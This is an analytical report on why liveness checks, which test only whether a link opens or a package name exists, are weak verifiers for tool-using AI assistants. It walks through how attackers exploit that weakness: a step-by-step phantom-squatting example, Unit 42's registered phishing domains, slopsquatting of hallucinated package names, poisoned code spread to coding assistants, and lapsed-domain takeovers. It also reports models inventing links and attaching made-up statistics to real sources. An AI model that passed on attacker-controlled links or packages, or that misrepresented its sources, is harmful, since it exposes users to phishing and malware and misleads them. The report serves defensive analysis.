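# Why liveness checks are weak verifiers for tool-using assistants

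## How assistants check a link or a package name before using it

An AI assistant with tools can open web pages, install software and send requests to other programs. Each action needs an address or a name, and language models sometimes write ones that are wrong or never existed. So designers often add a small test before the action to see whether the link opens, the package exists or the server answers. This test is called a *liveness check*, and it tests only whether something answers at the address or name.

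Suppose a user asks an assistant for their bank's login page. The model writes an address and a script requests it. The page loads, so the assistant gives the user the link.

Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes a test by Netcraft, a company that tracks phishing (fake pages that collect people's passwords). Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, in the plain wording a person might use after losing a bookmark. Of the 97 domains the models gave, 64 belonged to the right brand. Netcraft's researchers also found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had answered a real question about the Wells Fargo login with a link to a copy of the bank's page, hosted for free on Google Sites, Google's website builder. Because the copy was online, a script that tested only whether the link opened would have passed it.

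### The parts of a web address

Take an imaginary bank with a login page at `https://login.northbank.example/account/signin?lang=en`. (The ending `.example` exists for use in documentation. Here it plays the part of `.com`.)

The first piece, `https`, names the protocol, the set of rules by which the two computers exchange data. The domain name comes next and reads from right to left. It ends in the public suffix, such as `com` or `co.uk`, under which independent parties can register names. The suffix plus one more label to its left makes the *registrable domain*, here `northbank.example`. This is the part that costs money. MDN's *What is a Domain Name?*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, explains that the holder doesn't own the name but pays a company called a registrar for the right to use it for one or more years. The holder has priority at renewal, and a name the holder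 lets go becomes available to anyone else.

The domain holder chooses the rest of the URL. `login` is a subdomain, and the bank can create as many of those as it likes. `/account/signin` is the path. According to MDN's *What is a URL?*, a path once gave a file's location on the server, but now it is mostly an abstraction that the server handles however its operator has set it up. The text after the question mark passes extra parameters to the server.

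This division matters for security because people and programs read the whole string. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, written for browser developers, warn that the subdomain, path and query are "completely under the control of the website" and can mislead a reader about who runs the site. The address `https://northbank.login-help.example/northbank/signin` contains the bank's name twice, but it belongs to whoever registered `login-help.example`. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 61,845 disguised addresses that exploit this control. The attacker starts with a fixed malicious domain and may write only the subdomain, path and parameters. One disguise turns a phrase about videos picked just for the reader into a subdomain. The attacker can reuse such a disguise with any domain.

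Shared hosting complicates this check. Thousands of unrelated people publish pages under `github.io`, so web.dev, Google's site for web developers, lists it as a public suffix. That means `example.github.io` counts as its own registrable domain. Google Sites instead puts the customer's words in the path. In the Wells Fargo case, the registrable domain did belong to Google, but whoever made the page chose the words "wells-fargologins" in the path.

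### What happens when a link "resolves"

Engineers say a link "resolves" when a request to it returns a page. MDN's *Populating the page* lists, in order, the steps that must succeed first.

1. **Name lookup.** The browser or script needs the server's IP address, the number by which the network finds a machine. It looks in its own memory, and failing that it sends the domain name to a server of the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the number. If nobody has registered the domain, there is no number to return and the attempt ends here.
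2. **Connection.** The two machines exchange three short messages to open a channel.
3. **Encryption.** For an `https` address they then agree on a cipher, and the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties an encryption key to the domain name. In its most common form the certificate shows that the server's operator controls that name, which is a much smaller claim than that the operator is the bank.
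4. **Request and response.** The browser asks for the page with a GET request. The server replies with a three-digit status code, some headers and the page itself.

A script that needs only the status code can send a HEAD request instead of a GET request, and the server replies with the headers but not the page. Some servers do not accept HEAD, so link checkers usually fall back on GET.

A liveness check relies mostly on the status code, and a few codes make up most of those a script receives. The official meanings below follow MDN's *HTTP response status codes*.

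| Code | Official meaning | What it can mean for a link checker |
|---|---|---|
| 200 OK | The request succeeded | A page exists, or the server sends 200 for every path |
| 301, 302 | The page has moved, for good or for now | The script has to follow the new address, perhaps to another domain |
| 403 Forbidden | The server refuses to hand over the content | The page needs a login, or the site blocks automated visitors |
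| 404 Not Found | The server cannot find the page | Somebody removed the page, mistyped the path or made it up |
| 429 Too Many Requests | The visitor has sent too many requests | The site is up and limits how often a script may call |

The 403 response causes the most trouble in practice. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that AI systems cite as sources, and many of their 403 responses came from academic publishers such as ScienceDirect. When they reopened 383 addresses that had returned 403, using an automated browser that behaves much more like a person's, only 0.3% were dead. Most of the others still led to a paywall or a block page, but on sites that were clearly running. A checker that treats 403 as "no such page" will therefore reject many good links.

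Even a 404 does not prove that a page is missing, because RFC 9110, the 2022 standard that defines these codes, lets a server send one to avoid disclosing that a page exists. The code also doesn't indicate whether an absence is temporary or permanent. More generally, a server sends whatever code its operator has configured it to send, so relying on a 200 from a stranger's server means trusting the stranger.

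### Looking up a package name

Programmers usually rely on *packages*, bundles of code that other people have published, which they install by name from a public registry. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When an assistant writes code that depends on a package, it has to produce the package's name, and it can invent one as easily as a web address. This report calls a domain, link or package name a *hallucinated name* if a model made it up and it did not exist when the model wrote it.

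The lookup is an ordinary web request. PyPI's *Index API* uses the real package `beautifulsoup4` as an example. A script sends a GET request for `/simple/beautifulsoup4/`, and PyPI returns status 200 with a list of the files in every available release. In the newer of its two formats, the list also gives each file's size, upload time and hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. PyPI ignores capitalization in package names and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character. If nobody has published a package under the requested name, PyPI returns 404.

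PyPI lists a hash for every file a publisher uploads. An installer checks the downloaded file against this hash to detect corruption or tampering in transit. A match doesn't show that the package is safe, because PyPI lists hashes for malicious uploads too.

To register a package name on npm, an author opens an account, writes some code, runs `npm init` to create a description file and then runs `npm publish`. According to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*, direct publishing requires two-factor authentication (a second proof of login besides the password) or a special access token. npm also offers a staged route, in which one of the package's own maintainers must approve the package before it goes live. These checks protect an existing author's account from intruders, but they don't test whether a new author is honest.

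Ordinary npm package names share one global list. A scoped name, such as `@org-name/package-name`, begins with the name of a user or organisation and belongs to that account, according to npm's *About public packages*. For ordinary names, npm relies largely on rules of conduct. It asks authors to avoid names that resemble an existing package or would "confuse others about authorship", and its *Dispute Resolution* policy forbids taking a name merely to reserve it. According to the policy, npm does not proactively scan the registry for such cases.

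### Propose, check, accept or retry

Assistants usually check links and package names with the same design, *generate-then-verify*. A model proposes an output, and a *verifier*, meaning any test run before the assistant uses the output, accepts or rejects it. If the verifier accepts, the assistant uses the output. Otherwise, the model receives the verdict and tries again until an output passes or the assistant gives up.

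Rao and colleagues built a clean example. Their tool, urlhealth, is 83 lines of Python. It sends a HEAD request to an address and sorts the result into one of four verdicts:

- LIVE, for status 200.
- DEAD, for a 404 where the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, holds a copy. The page once existed and has gone.
- LIKELY_HALLUCINATED, for a 404 with no archived copy. The page probably never existed.
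- UNKNOWN, for every other code and for failed connections. The check ran and could not settle the matter.

Rao and colleagues then gave the tool to three models, along with 435 questions written by experts in various fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could call it while searching the web and writing an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn, because Google's interface did not allow both at once. The models replaced links that failed and checked again, typically over two rounds for Gemini and GPT-5.1 and four for Claude. The share of broken links in the final answers fell below 1% for all three.

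A verifier makes a *false acceptance* when it passes an output it should have rejected, and a *false rejection* when it rejects a good one. An example of a false rejection is a checker discarding a journal article because the publisher's site blocked the script with a 403 error.

Whether a verdict is a false acceptance depends on what the assistant needed to know. If urlhealth checked the fake Wells Fargo page, the verdict LIVE would be correct, because the page loaded. But if the designer added the check to make sure users reach their own bank, the same verdict is a dangerous false acceptance, even when the code works as intended.

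Other liveness checks follow the same pattern. Before an assistant sends an email, a script can look up whether the domain after the @ sign has a mail server on record. Before it cites a paper, a script can test whether the paper's DOI (a permanent identifier that forwards to the publisher's page) leads anywhere. Rao and colleagues mention invented references, and this test would catch the ones with non-existent DOIs. Before using a tool server (a program that offers it extra functions over the network), the assistant can send the server a short message and wait for a reply. In face recognition, "liveness detection" instead means testing whether a living person, rather than a photograph or mask, is in front of the camera.

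### Why designers like these checks

A HEAD request is an appealing check because it takes a fraction of a second on a healthy connection and moves very little data. A script can also send many at once. Rao and colleagues ran 60 in parallel to check the 168,021 addresses in the larger of their two collections. The method requires no model training and hardly any code to maintain.

The verdict is also deterministic, since the same response always produces the same result, although a site's response can change from one hour to the next if the site goes down or starts to limit visitors. A second language model acting as judge might give different answers on different runs, and a well-written page might persuade it. A script that reads only the status code can't be persuaded this way, because the page's text isn't part of its input.

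Above all, checking whether an address exists requires no judgement, whereas somebody has to read and interpret a page to decide whether it supports the claim that cites it. Rao and colleagues call the existence of an address "binary and externally verifiable", and they treat it as the question that logically comes first, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. That seems right to me, though incomplete.

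A liveness check is less reliable when other people can register the names a model invents. Models invent domains and package names by accident, and in most cases the name remains unregistered, so the check catches the error. But registrars and registries will give an unused name to almost anyone who asks, and whoever registers it controls what the check finds there, so an invented name can pass.

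## What a liveness check catches when nobody is attacking

AI systems that cite web pages produce dead links often enough to make a quick check worthwhile. Rao and colleagues measured the rate in two sets of answers. The first consisted of reports that ten models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for DRBench, a benchmark of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links failed to resolve, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. The second set came from three newer models with web search, which answered questions from ExpertQA, a collection of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links in those answers, 8.2% failed.

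The size of the first set is less clear. Rao and colleagues give 53,090 links for DRBench, but the counts for their ten models add up to 23,269. The benchmark holds output from 23 models, so the larger figure probably includes links from models the researchers left out of the analysis.

Rates varied a good deal by system. Deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report, invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for models that run a single search. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounts for that gap. It invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, less than most of the single-search models. Rates also varied by subject. Among Claude Sonnet 4.5's links, 4.0% failed in mathematics and 17.4% failed in healthcare and medicine. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

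### Dead pages and invented ones

A link can fail because the page has since disappeared, which web researchers call *link rot*, or because the model made the address up. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew Research Center study, which found that a quarter of the web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. If a system cites vanished pages, it needs a fresher search index. Invented addresses call for a tighter rule about what the system may cite, such as only pages it has opened.

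DEAD and LIKELY_HALLUCINATED pages both usually produce a 404, so urlhealth relies on the Wayback Machine to tell them apart. According to PyPI's *urlhealth* page, the tool also returns the address of the archived copy for a DEAD page, so an assistant could cite that copy instead.

Separating invented links from links to pages that have gone offline can reverse a ranking. In the DRBench reports, 10.1% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent failed, compared with 5.4% of those from GPT-4.1. But 65% of the agent's failed links were to real pages that had gone offline, while all of GPT-4.1's were invented, so GPT-4.1 invented links at a higher rate (5.4%, compared with about 3.5%). Three other OpenAI search models also had no vanished pages among their failures. Rao and colleagues think this pattern fits a model that writes addresses without taking them from its search results, but they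 could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

The archive lookup is much better at showing that a page existed than at showing that it didn't, because a missing snapshot may only mean that the archive's crawler (the program that visits and saves pages) never got there. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, which is doubtful, because a real page that vanished before anyone saved it counts as invented and pushes those rates up.

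The gaps are also growing. Lozo (2026) reports that 241 sites, including those of the New York Times and USA Today, refuse the archive's crawler to keep AI companies from training on saved articles. heise online's *Fighting AI training* cites an analysis by the Nieman Journalism Lab at Harvard that counted more than 340 local news sites that restrict the crawler. LIKELY_HALLUCINATED is therefore weaker evidence than the name suggests when the link is to a recent news article.

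### Letting the model repair its links

Three models improved a lot when Rao and colleagues gave them the tool and let them replace failed links. The first two columns of figures compare results on the same 435 questions without and with the tool. The last column gives the share of links that urlhealth could not classify, out of all those a model proposed along the way.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links in final answers with it | Verdict UNKNOWN |
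|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

That is a good improvement for a few web requests per link and no retraining, but it depends on the model using the check's result sensibly. In preliminary runs, Rao and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a much smaller OpenAI model, which called the tool correctly and then proposed the flagged addresses again. Some questions went through as many as 14 rounds, 48 invented links persisted, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were not live. A script could have deleted the flagged links from the finished answer without relying on the model.

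### Links the check cannot settle

The figures below 1% count only links that the tool confirmed as broken, not those it marked UNKNOWN, which made up 10–20% of the links the models proposed. Rao and colleagues sampled 600 UNKNOWN links from answers the models had written without the tool and opened each one in their automated browser. About 32% displayed normally, another 57% led to a paywall, a block page or a rate limit on a site that was plainly running, and 11% were dead.

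The first response turns out to predict the outcome rather well:

| First response to the script | Links in the sample | Dead when opened in the browser |
|---|---|---|
| 403 Forbidden | 383 | 0.3% |
| 429 Too Many Requests | 110 | 0.9% |
| Connection error | 65 | 47.7% |
| Any other code | 42 | 76.2% |

The UNKNOWN verdict mixes cases that a checker could treat differently. A 403 or a 429 nearly always comes from a live site, a failed connection is about as likely to come from a live site as a dead one, and the remaining codes mostly mean that the page is gone. Rejecting every UNKNOWN link discards about eight links to working sites for each dead one.

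Accepting all the UNKNOWN links also causes a problem, though a smaller one, because some of them are dead. If the sample is representative, 11% are dead, and UNKNOWN links make up as much as a fifth of the total, so accepting them adds up to about two dead links per hundred. The true share of dead links after self-correction is therefore probably between 1.5% and 3%. This is a rough estimate because the sample came from answers written without the tool.

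False rejections are also more common in some subjects than others, because academic publishers block scripts more than most sites do. In the ExpertQA answers, 21–25% of the architecture links returned a 403, depending on the model, compared with only 3–9% of the law links. An assistant that treated a 403 as a failure and looked for another source would tend to replace journals with sites that allow scripts, regardless of their quality.

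A single site can also distort the measurements. Reddit links made up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations, and Reddit aggressively limits automated visits. Rao and colleagues opened some of these links individually, found they worked, and counted all 15,273 as live. If they had counted them all as dead, GPT-5.1's failure rate would have risen from 8.5% to 26.7%.

Blocking extends beyond publishers and forums. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), a paper on how AI agents fetch web pages, cites a measurement in which 7–15% of the 10,000 most popular sites turned automated browsers away, depending on how the researchers set up the browser. The measurement counted only status codes 403, 429 and 503, so it missed sites that block visitors with a page whose status is 200.

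### Dead pages that return 200

A server that can't find a page should return a 404, but some return a 200 with a substitute, such as an apology, the site's home page or an unrelated page. Bar-Yossef, Broder and colleagues (2004), in *Sic Transit Gloria Telae*, named these cases *soft 404s* and counted them. Of 1,000 randomly chosen pages, 456 had already disappeared. The other 544 contained 1,244 dead links, and 205 of those (about 16%) were soft 404s, which a script that read only the status code would have passed.

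Those figures describe the web of two decades ago, but the causes remain. In its guidance for website owners, Google mentions a broken connection to the site's database, a missing JavaScript file and an empty page of internal search results. The urlhealth tool can't detect these problems because its published rules don't include checking the page's content.

Bar-Yossef and colleagues also worked out how to detect most soft 404s. The idea is to find out how the server treats an address that can't exist:

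1. Request the address in question. If the server returns an error, the page is dead and the test is over.
2. Request a second address in the same folder, with 25 random letters as the file name. There are 26<sup>25</sup> such names, or about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup>, so the chance of hitting a real page is negligible.
3. If the random address produces an error, the server reports missing pages properly, and the original page counts as alive.
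4. If the random address also succeeds, compare the two responses. If both requests went through the same number of redirects, and ended at the same address or at nearly identical text, the original page is a soft 404.

The folder matters because a large site may run different servers for different sections. When the researchers requested nonsense addresses on IBM's site, one at the top level returned a 404, but one under `/us` returned the home page of the US section.

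Soft 404s hide invented links as well as old ones. If a model makes up a path on a site that answers every request with a 200, the link passes and counts in the statistics as a working citation. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* cites an estimate that 7.35% of servers respond this way to requests for unknown documents. Rao and colleagues' rates of invented links leave out such cases, which partly offsets the overcount from gaps in the archive.

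The random-address test fails on a site's front page. Bar-Yossef and colleagues had to assume that a front page is never a soft 404, because on some legitimate sites the front page and a nonsense address both redirect to the same place. The test therefore misses lapsed domains that someone else has registered, often to show advertisements. The front page loads, the server may work correctly, and the comparison doesn't show that the domain has changed hands. An advertiser is fairly harmless, but an attacker could register the domain just as easily.

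A page's content can change after someone cites it, even if the page stays with its original owner. *SemLink* (2026), which proposes a tool for checking links by meaning, calls this "semantic drift" when the content no longer fits the context of the link. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2016 study of scholarly references to web pages, which found that more than 75% pointed to content that had changed since the citation. Many of those changes may have been trivial, but a status code doesn't show whether they were.

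### Working links that do not support the sentence

A check's *scope* is the exact statement it tests. A link checker tests the statement "this page loads", but people who follow a citation usually want a page that supports the sentence citing it.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured the gap between the two. They gave 14 models 130 research questions and had each one search the web and write reports with citations. A program paired every citation with the sentences it was attached to, and each pair went through three tests. "Link Works" checks whether the page opens, "Relevant Content" whether it is about the same topic as the sentence, and "Fact Check" whether it supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A second language model judged topic and support.

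Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94% on working links. But the 11 frontier models (the leading commercial ones; the other three were open-source) scored between 39% and 77% on support.

Take 100 typical citations by GPT-5.4. All 100 pages open, 94 are on topic, and 48 support the sentence. If the designer wanted supported sentences, a liveness check on these citations makes 52 false acceptances and catches none of the errors. The same calculation for some of the other models gives:

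| Model | Pages that open, of 100 | On topic | Support the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99 | 96 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 83 | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99 | 87 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 61 | 34 |

The check helps most where links often break. Of every 100 citations from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-source model, it would remove 19 and leave 81, of which 34 support their sentences. This raises the supported share from 34% to 42%, but most of the remaining citations still don't support their sentences. A high share of working links also doesn't predict a high share of supported sentences. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same share of working links, but Opus has about twice the share of supported sentences.

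Onweller and colleagues then varied how much searching a model could do. They capped the number of tool calls at seven levels between 2 and 150, for two models. Five of the levels show the pattern:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: links work | GPT-5.4: supported | Claude Opus 4.6: links work | Claude Opus 4.6: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
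| 50 | 98.6% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the share of working links stayed above 92%. Anyone who monitored only the links would have seen no problem at any setting. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with many sources confuses which fact came from which source. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. For example, more searching may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. It's also unclear whether the effect extends beyond these two models.

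The support scores need some caution because a language model assigned them. Onweller and colleagues calibrated this judge by reviewing only 50–100 of its thousands of decisions by hand. Their strict scoring rules also push the scores down. A sentence fails if the judge is uncertain, and they treat a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to support.

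Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a related judge and compared it with people in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, which gives some idea of how far such a judge can be wrong. On 50 sentences, its verdict matched the human label 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 between the judge and humans, and 0.71 between two humans working separately. The labels distinguished several kinds of citation error, so some mismatches concerned the kind of error rather than whether there was one. Even if the judge for GPT-5.4 was wrong on 24% of citations and every mistake counted against the model, the number of supported sentences would rise from 48 to 72 in 100, still far below the 100 pages that opened.

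Hirsch and colleagues also found low citation support in three leading open-source deep research systems. The cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. Part of the problem is poor bookkeeping, since MS-Agent sometimes cites its own internal notes instead of the web pages they are based on. More seriously, the component that writes TrajectoryKit's final report repeatedly attaches invented, precise statistics to real sources that don't contain them. A link checker passes these citations because the sources are online.

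## How an attacker passes a liveness check

An attacker can pass a liveness check by creating the page or package it looks for. The script then correctly reports that the page loads or the package exists, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the check or break into anything.

The imaginary Northbank's real domain is `northbank.example`. Suppose that models asked for its business login often answer with `northbank-business.example`, which nobody has registered.

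1. The attacker asks several models for Northbank's addresses and notes which invented ones keep coming back.
2. The attacker registers `northbank-business.example`. The name lookup, which used to fail, now returns a server's number.
3. The attacker puts a copy of the bank's login page on that server and obtains a certificate, which requires only control of the name.
4. A user asks an assistant for the business login. The model invents the same name, the script requests it, the server returns 200, and the assistant passes on the link.

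A liveness check would catch the model's mistake before the attacker registers the invented name in step 2, but accepts it afterwards, and rerunning the check won't help. Attackers can also do without an invented name by buying one that used to be genuine, or by opening a free account on a hosting platform and using the platform's name.

### Domains that models invent

Netcraft's test of login addresses gives a rough idea of how many names are open to this attack. For the 50 brands, Rashid reports 131 hostnames (full server names, subdomains included) on 97 domains. Of those domains, 64 belonged to the right brand. About a third did not, with 5 belonging to unrelated businesses and 28 unregistered, parked or empty. A parked domain has a holder but no real site, and often shows only advertisements.

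A liveness check would have rejected the unregistered domains in that third, but accepted the five unrelated businesses and any parked domain that returned a page. Krebs on Security, a news site about cybercrime, reported in December 2025 that most parked domains now serve malicious content. Rashid doesn't say how many of the 28 were unregistered, so the number an attacker could have registered that day is unknown.

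Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2026. It named the attack *phantom squatting*, which means registering a domain that language models invent for a real brand. Its researchers built a program that gathered information on each of 913 brands and then generated questions about the brand's portals and developer services. They asked two models 685,339 of these questions and collected 2.1 million different URLs.

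About 37% of the URLs (809,455) did not resolve. Security databases had already flagged another 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious, two thirds of them for malware and a sixth for phishing. A liveness check sorts these URLs backwards for security, rejecting the unresolved ones, which attackers have not yet used, and accepting every malicious one that is still online.

The failed URLs contain at most about 87,630 domains that an attacker could register, although Unit 42 puts the number at about 250,000. In Unit 42's own breakdown, the model had invented only the path in half of the failed URLs and only the subdomain in another 39.5%. Somebody already held the domains in those URLs, so an outsider couldn't register them. Only 10.8%, about 87,630 URLs, had an unregistered root domain, and each URL has just one root domain. That still allows up to 96 unregistered domains per brand, which is enough for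 an attacker.

These studies don't establish how often ordinary users would meet these names. Unit 42 wrote its questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. One asked for the "administrative dashboard" of a postal marketplace's campaigns, which invites a model to supply an address even if none exists. Both models were also small, cheap ones from April and June 2025. Netcraft's questions were closer to what people type, but its sample was tiny. Both companies sell protection against this kind of attack.

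Lowering a model's *temperature*, which controls how often it picks a less likely next word, only modestly reduced the share of URLs that failed to resolve. The share was 43.1% at the highest of three temperatures and 34.6% at the lowest. A name that a model repeats at low temperature is more useful to an attacker because many users will receive it.

Unit 42 kept a watch list of the unregistered names and waited to see who would register them. It puts the gap between prediction and registration at 18 to 51 days, and describes six cases:

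| Imitated organisation | Gap between prediction and registration | What the attacker did with the domain |
|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | Ran a phishing kit that stole card and bank details |
| A national postal service | 51 days | Offered a malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days | Collected passwords from users in Bangladesh |
| A rival betting company | 40 days | Did the same, under a name registered within 18 minutes of the other |
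| A European retail bank | 35 days | Unit 42 reports only that someone registered the name again |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months before the prediction | Collected passwords from company staff |

In the marketplace case, both models produced the domain at all three temperatures on March 8, 2026. Someone registered it on March 31, when the phishing kit was already on the server. The kit copied the real shop's pages as they changed, so a visitor would have seen current listings. In the Android case, the fake page copied the postal service's colours and claimed more than two million users.

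These cases show that attackers register names that models also invent, but not that the attackers got the names from a model or that any victim arrived through one. Unit 42 thinks the attacker and the model reached the marketplace domain by the same mechanism, and points out that the attacker wrote the kit with an AI coding assistant. But the attacker may have used the assistant to write code without asking it for a domain. The names in the table that Unit 42 partly discloses consist of a brand plus a word like "login" or "business", and phishers came up with such names long before language models existed. The bank in the Emirates fits this explanation well, since its attacker came first. With a watch list of tens of thousands of such names, a few matches would turn up by chance.

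The check passes if the model produces a name that the attacker controls, so how the attacker thought of the name hardly matters to the assistant's user.

Some attackers spread a name of their own instead of waiting for a model to invent one. Rashid describes a fake programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, that sent its users' transactions to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, under accounts with photographs and plausible histories, apparently so that coding assistants would pick it up. Netcraft found at least five developers who copied the code into their own projects, some of which showed signs of AI tools. The interface answered requests, so it would have passed an endpoint check.

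### Packages that models invent

The corresponding attack on package registries, called *slopsquatting*, is older. The attacker uploads a malicious package under a name that models tend to make up and waits for someone to install it. A false acceptance is more dangerous here than with a web page, because installing a package can run the attacker's code immediately, whereas a visitor to a phishing page still has to type a password.

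Spracklen and colleagues presented the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models produced 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which came from a single model each.

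In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces the earlier results because Churilov had been counting some real packages as invented. For this version, Churilov looked up every doubtful name in the live registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four lookups agreed. Churilov also compared dates, so a package published after the model named it still counted as invented.

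For each of the five models, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it named did not exist. The better commercial models had about the same rate two years earlier. Open models have since caught up with commercial ones, and the rate for DeepSeek's open model, 4.8%, is similar to the others. The models could not search, and an assistant that looks packages up before writing might do much better.

The overlap between models is more useful to an attacker than the rate. All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, so a single upload could reach users of four companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials, which refer to a package by an informal name. Others follow a naming pattern that the real package doesn't use. Neither cause is specific to one company's training, so one company can't remove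 the shared names by itself.

The registries block some of the names on the list. Four of the 16 JavaScript names are scoped to an existing organisation, so outsiders can't publish packages under them. The security company Socket judged the other 12 to be open. PyPI's security team said its list of forbidden names and its spelling rules left 41 names open on an earlier, longer version of Churilov's list, but it didn't say which ones.

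Wrong names can also come from a company's own documentation. Many websites now publish files called `llms.txt` with instructions for AI agents on how to use the site. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes researchers who found references to unclaimed names in such files on 120 domains. The researchers registered a package name from the documentation, and a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). An agent in that position is following instructions on a genuine site rather than inventing a name, and the package exists.

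### Existing packages that nobody meant

Existence checks would be failing on a large scale if attackers had already registered many of the names that models invent. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) come close to saying that this is happening. They tested two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 300 Python requests. About a third of the requests were adversarial, and some of these named made-up packages outright. A detector then looked up every package on PyPI. If the package existed, a small statistical model assessed whether it looked genuine, based on its name and the registry's description.

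The detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. For 89 of these, PyPI had no package under that name. For the other 90, the package existed, but Raj and Sahu call these squats or low-quality lookalikes. A check for existence alone would have passed all 90.

It is easy to read too much into the figure, because the statistical model relied mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether its description links to GitHub, which hosts most open-source code. PyPI doesn't show outsiders the number of maintainers, so the count is zero for nearly every package. Raj and Sahu acknowledge this, and say they didn't inspect the flagged packages for malware.

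A second problem with the 90 flags is that Python packages often have one name for installing and another for use in code. For example, a programmer installs `Pillow` but writes `import PIL`. Raj and Sahu's detector collected names from import lines as well as install commands, and 36 of the 90 flags are for `pil`. Another 18 are for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are also import names of well-known projects. So up to 54 of the 90 flags may come from correct code. Churilov removed such names from the count unless a model had also used them in an install command.

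Installing a package under its import name is still a mistake, though usually an innocent one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names from a paper on invented packages and found that all four exist on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The `tabula` package on PyPI formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDFs and was last released in November 2012. If an assistant installs it for PDF extraction, the existence check has falsely accepted the wrong package, even though no attacker planted it.

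Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *ConfuGuard* on whether packages with suspicious names are dangerous. They drew a random sample of packages whose names resembled those of other packages but in which scanners had found no malware. Of the 601 they could still open, they judged 464 (77%) to be benign and 137 (23%) to be probable attacks in waiting. They inferred the probable attacks from signs such as thin documentation, which aren't proof. But in 32 of 240 confirmed attacks on npm (13%), the attacker did wait, adding the malware at least five days after the first release. So a package that was harmless when scanned may contain malware when the assistant installs it a week later.

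### Names that used to be genuine

A model can reproduce an address exactly and still send the user to an attacker if the attacker has acquired that address since the training data was collected. Making the model invent fewer addresses does not prevent this.

A domain may lapse because a company closes, a merger leaves nobody in charge of renewals, or a reminder goes to an employee who has left. For most endings, such as `.com`, the old holder then has some weeks to recover the name before the registry releases it. Specialist services watch the release dates and try to register the best names within moments. Infoblox, which sells network protection, found that new holders registered about 65,000 lapsed domains a day in the first half of 2026, roughly one in five new registrations.

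Infoblox documents a case involving a marketing service that used a domain to deliver files to its customers' websites, including those of major media companies. A larger company bought the service, and the domain expired. The media sites kept requesting files from it for years and got no response, which apparently nobody noticed. In February 2026 an attacker bought the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

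A link checker would have correctly marked those addresses as dead for years, then marked them as live in the month they became dangerous, because the attack itself made them live.

Most buyers of lapsed names aren't attackers. Many are investors who hope to sell at a profit, and security firms buy names to keep attackers from getting them. Infoblox tried to work out how many of the domains went to each kind of buyer but found that public records weren't enough to determine this. The figure of 65,000 a day therefore measures the opportunity for attack and is a poor guide to how many attackers use it.

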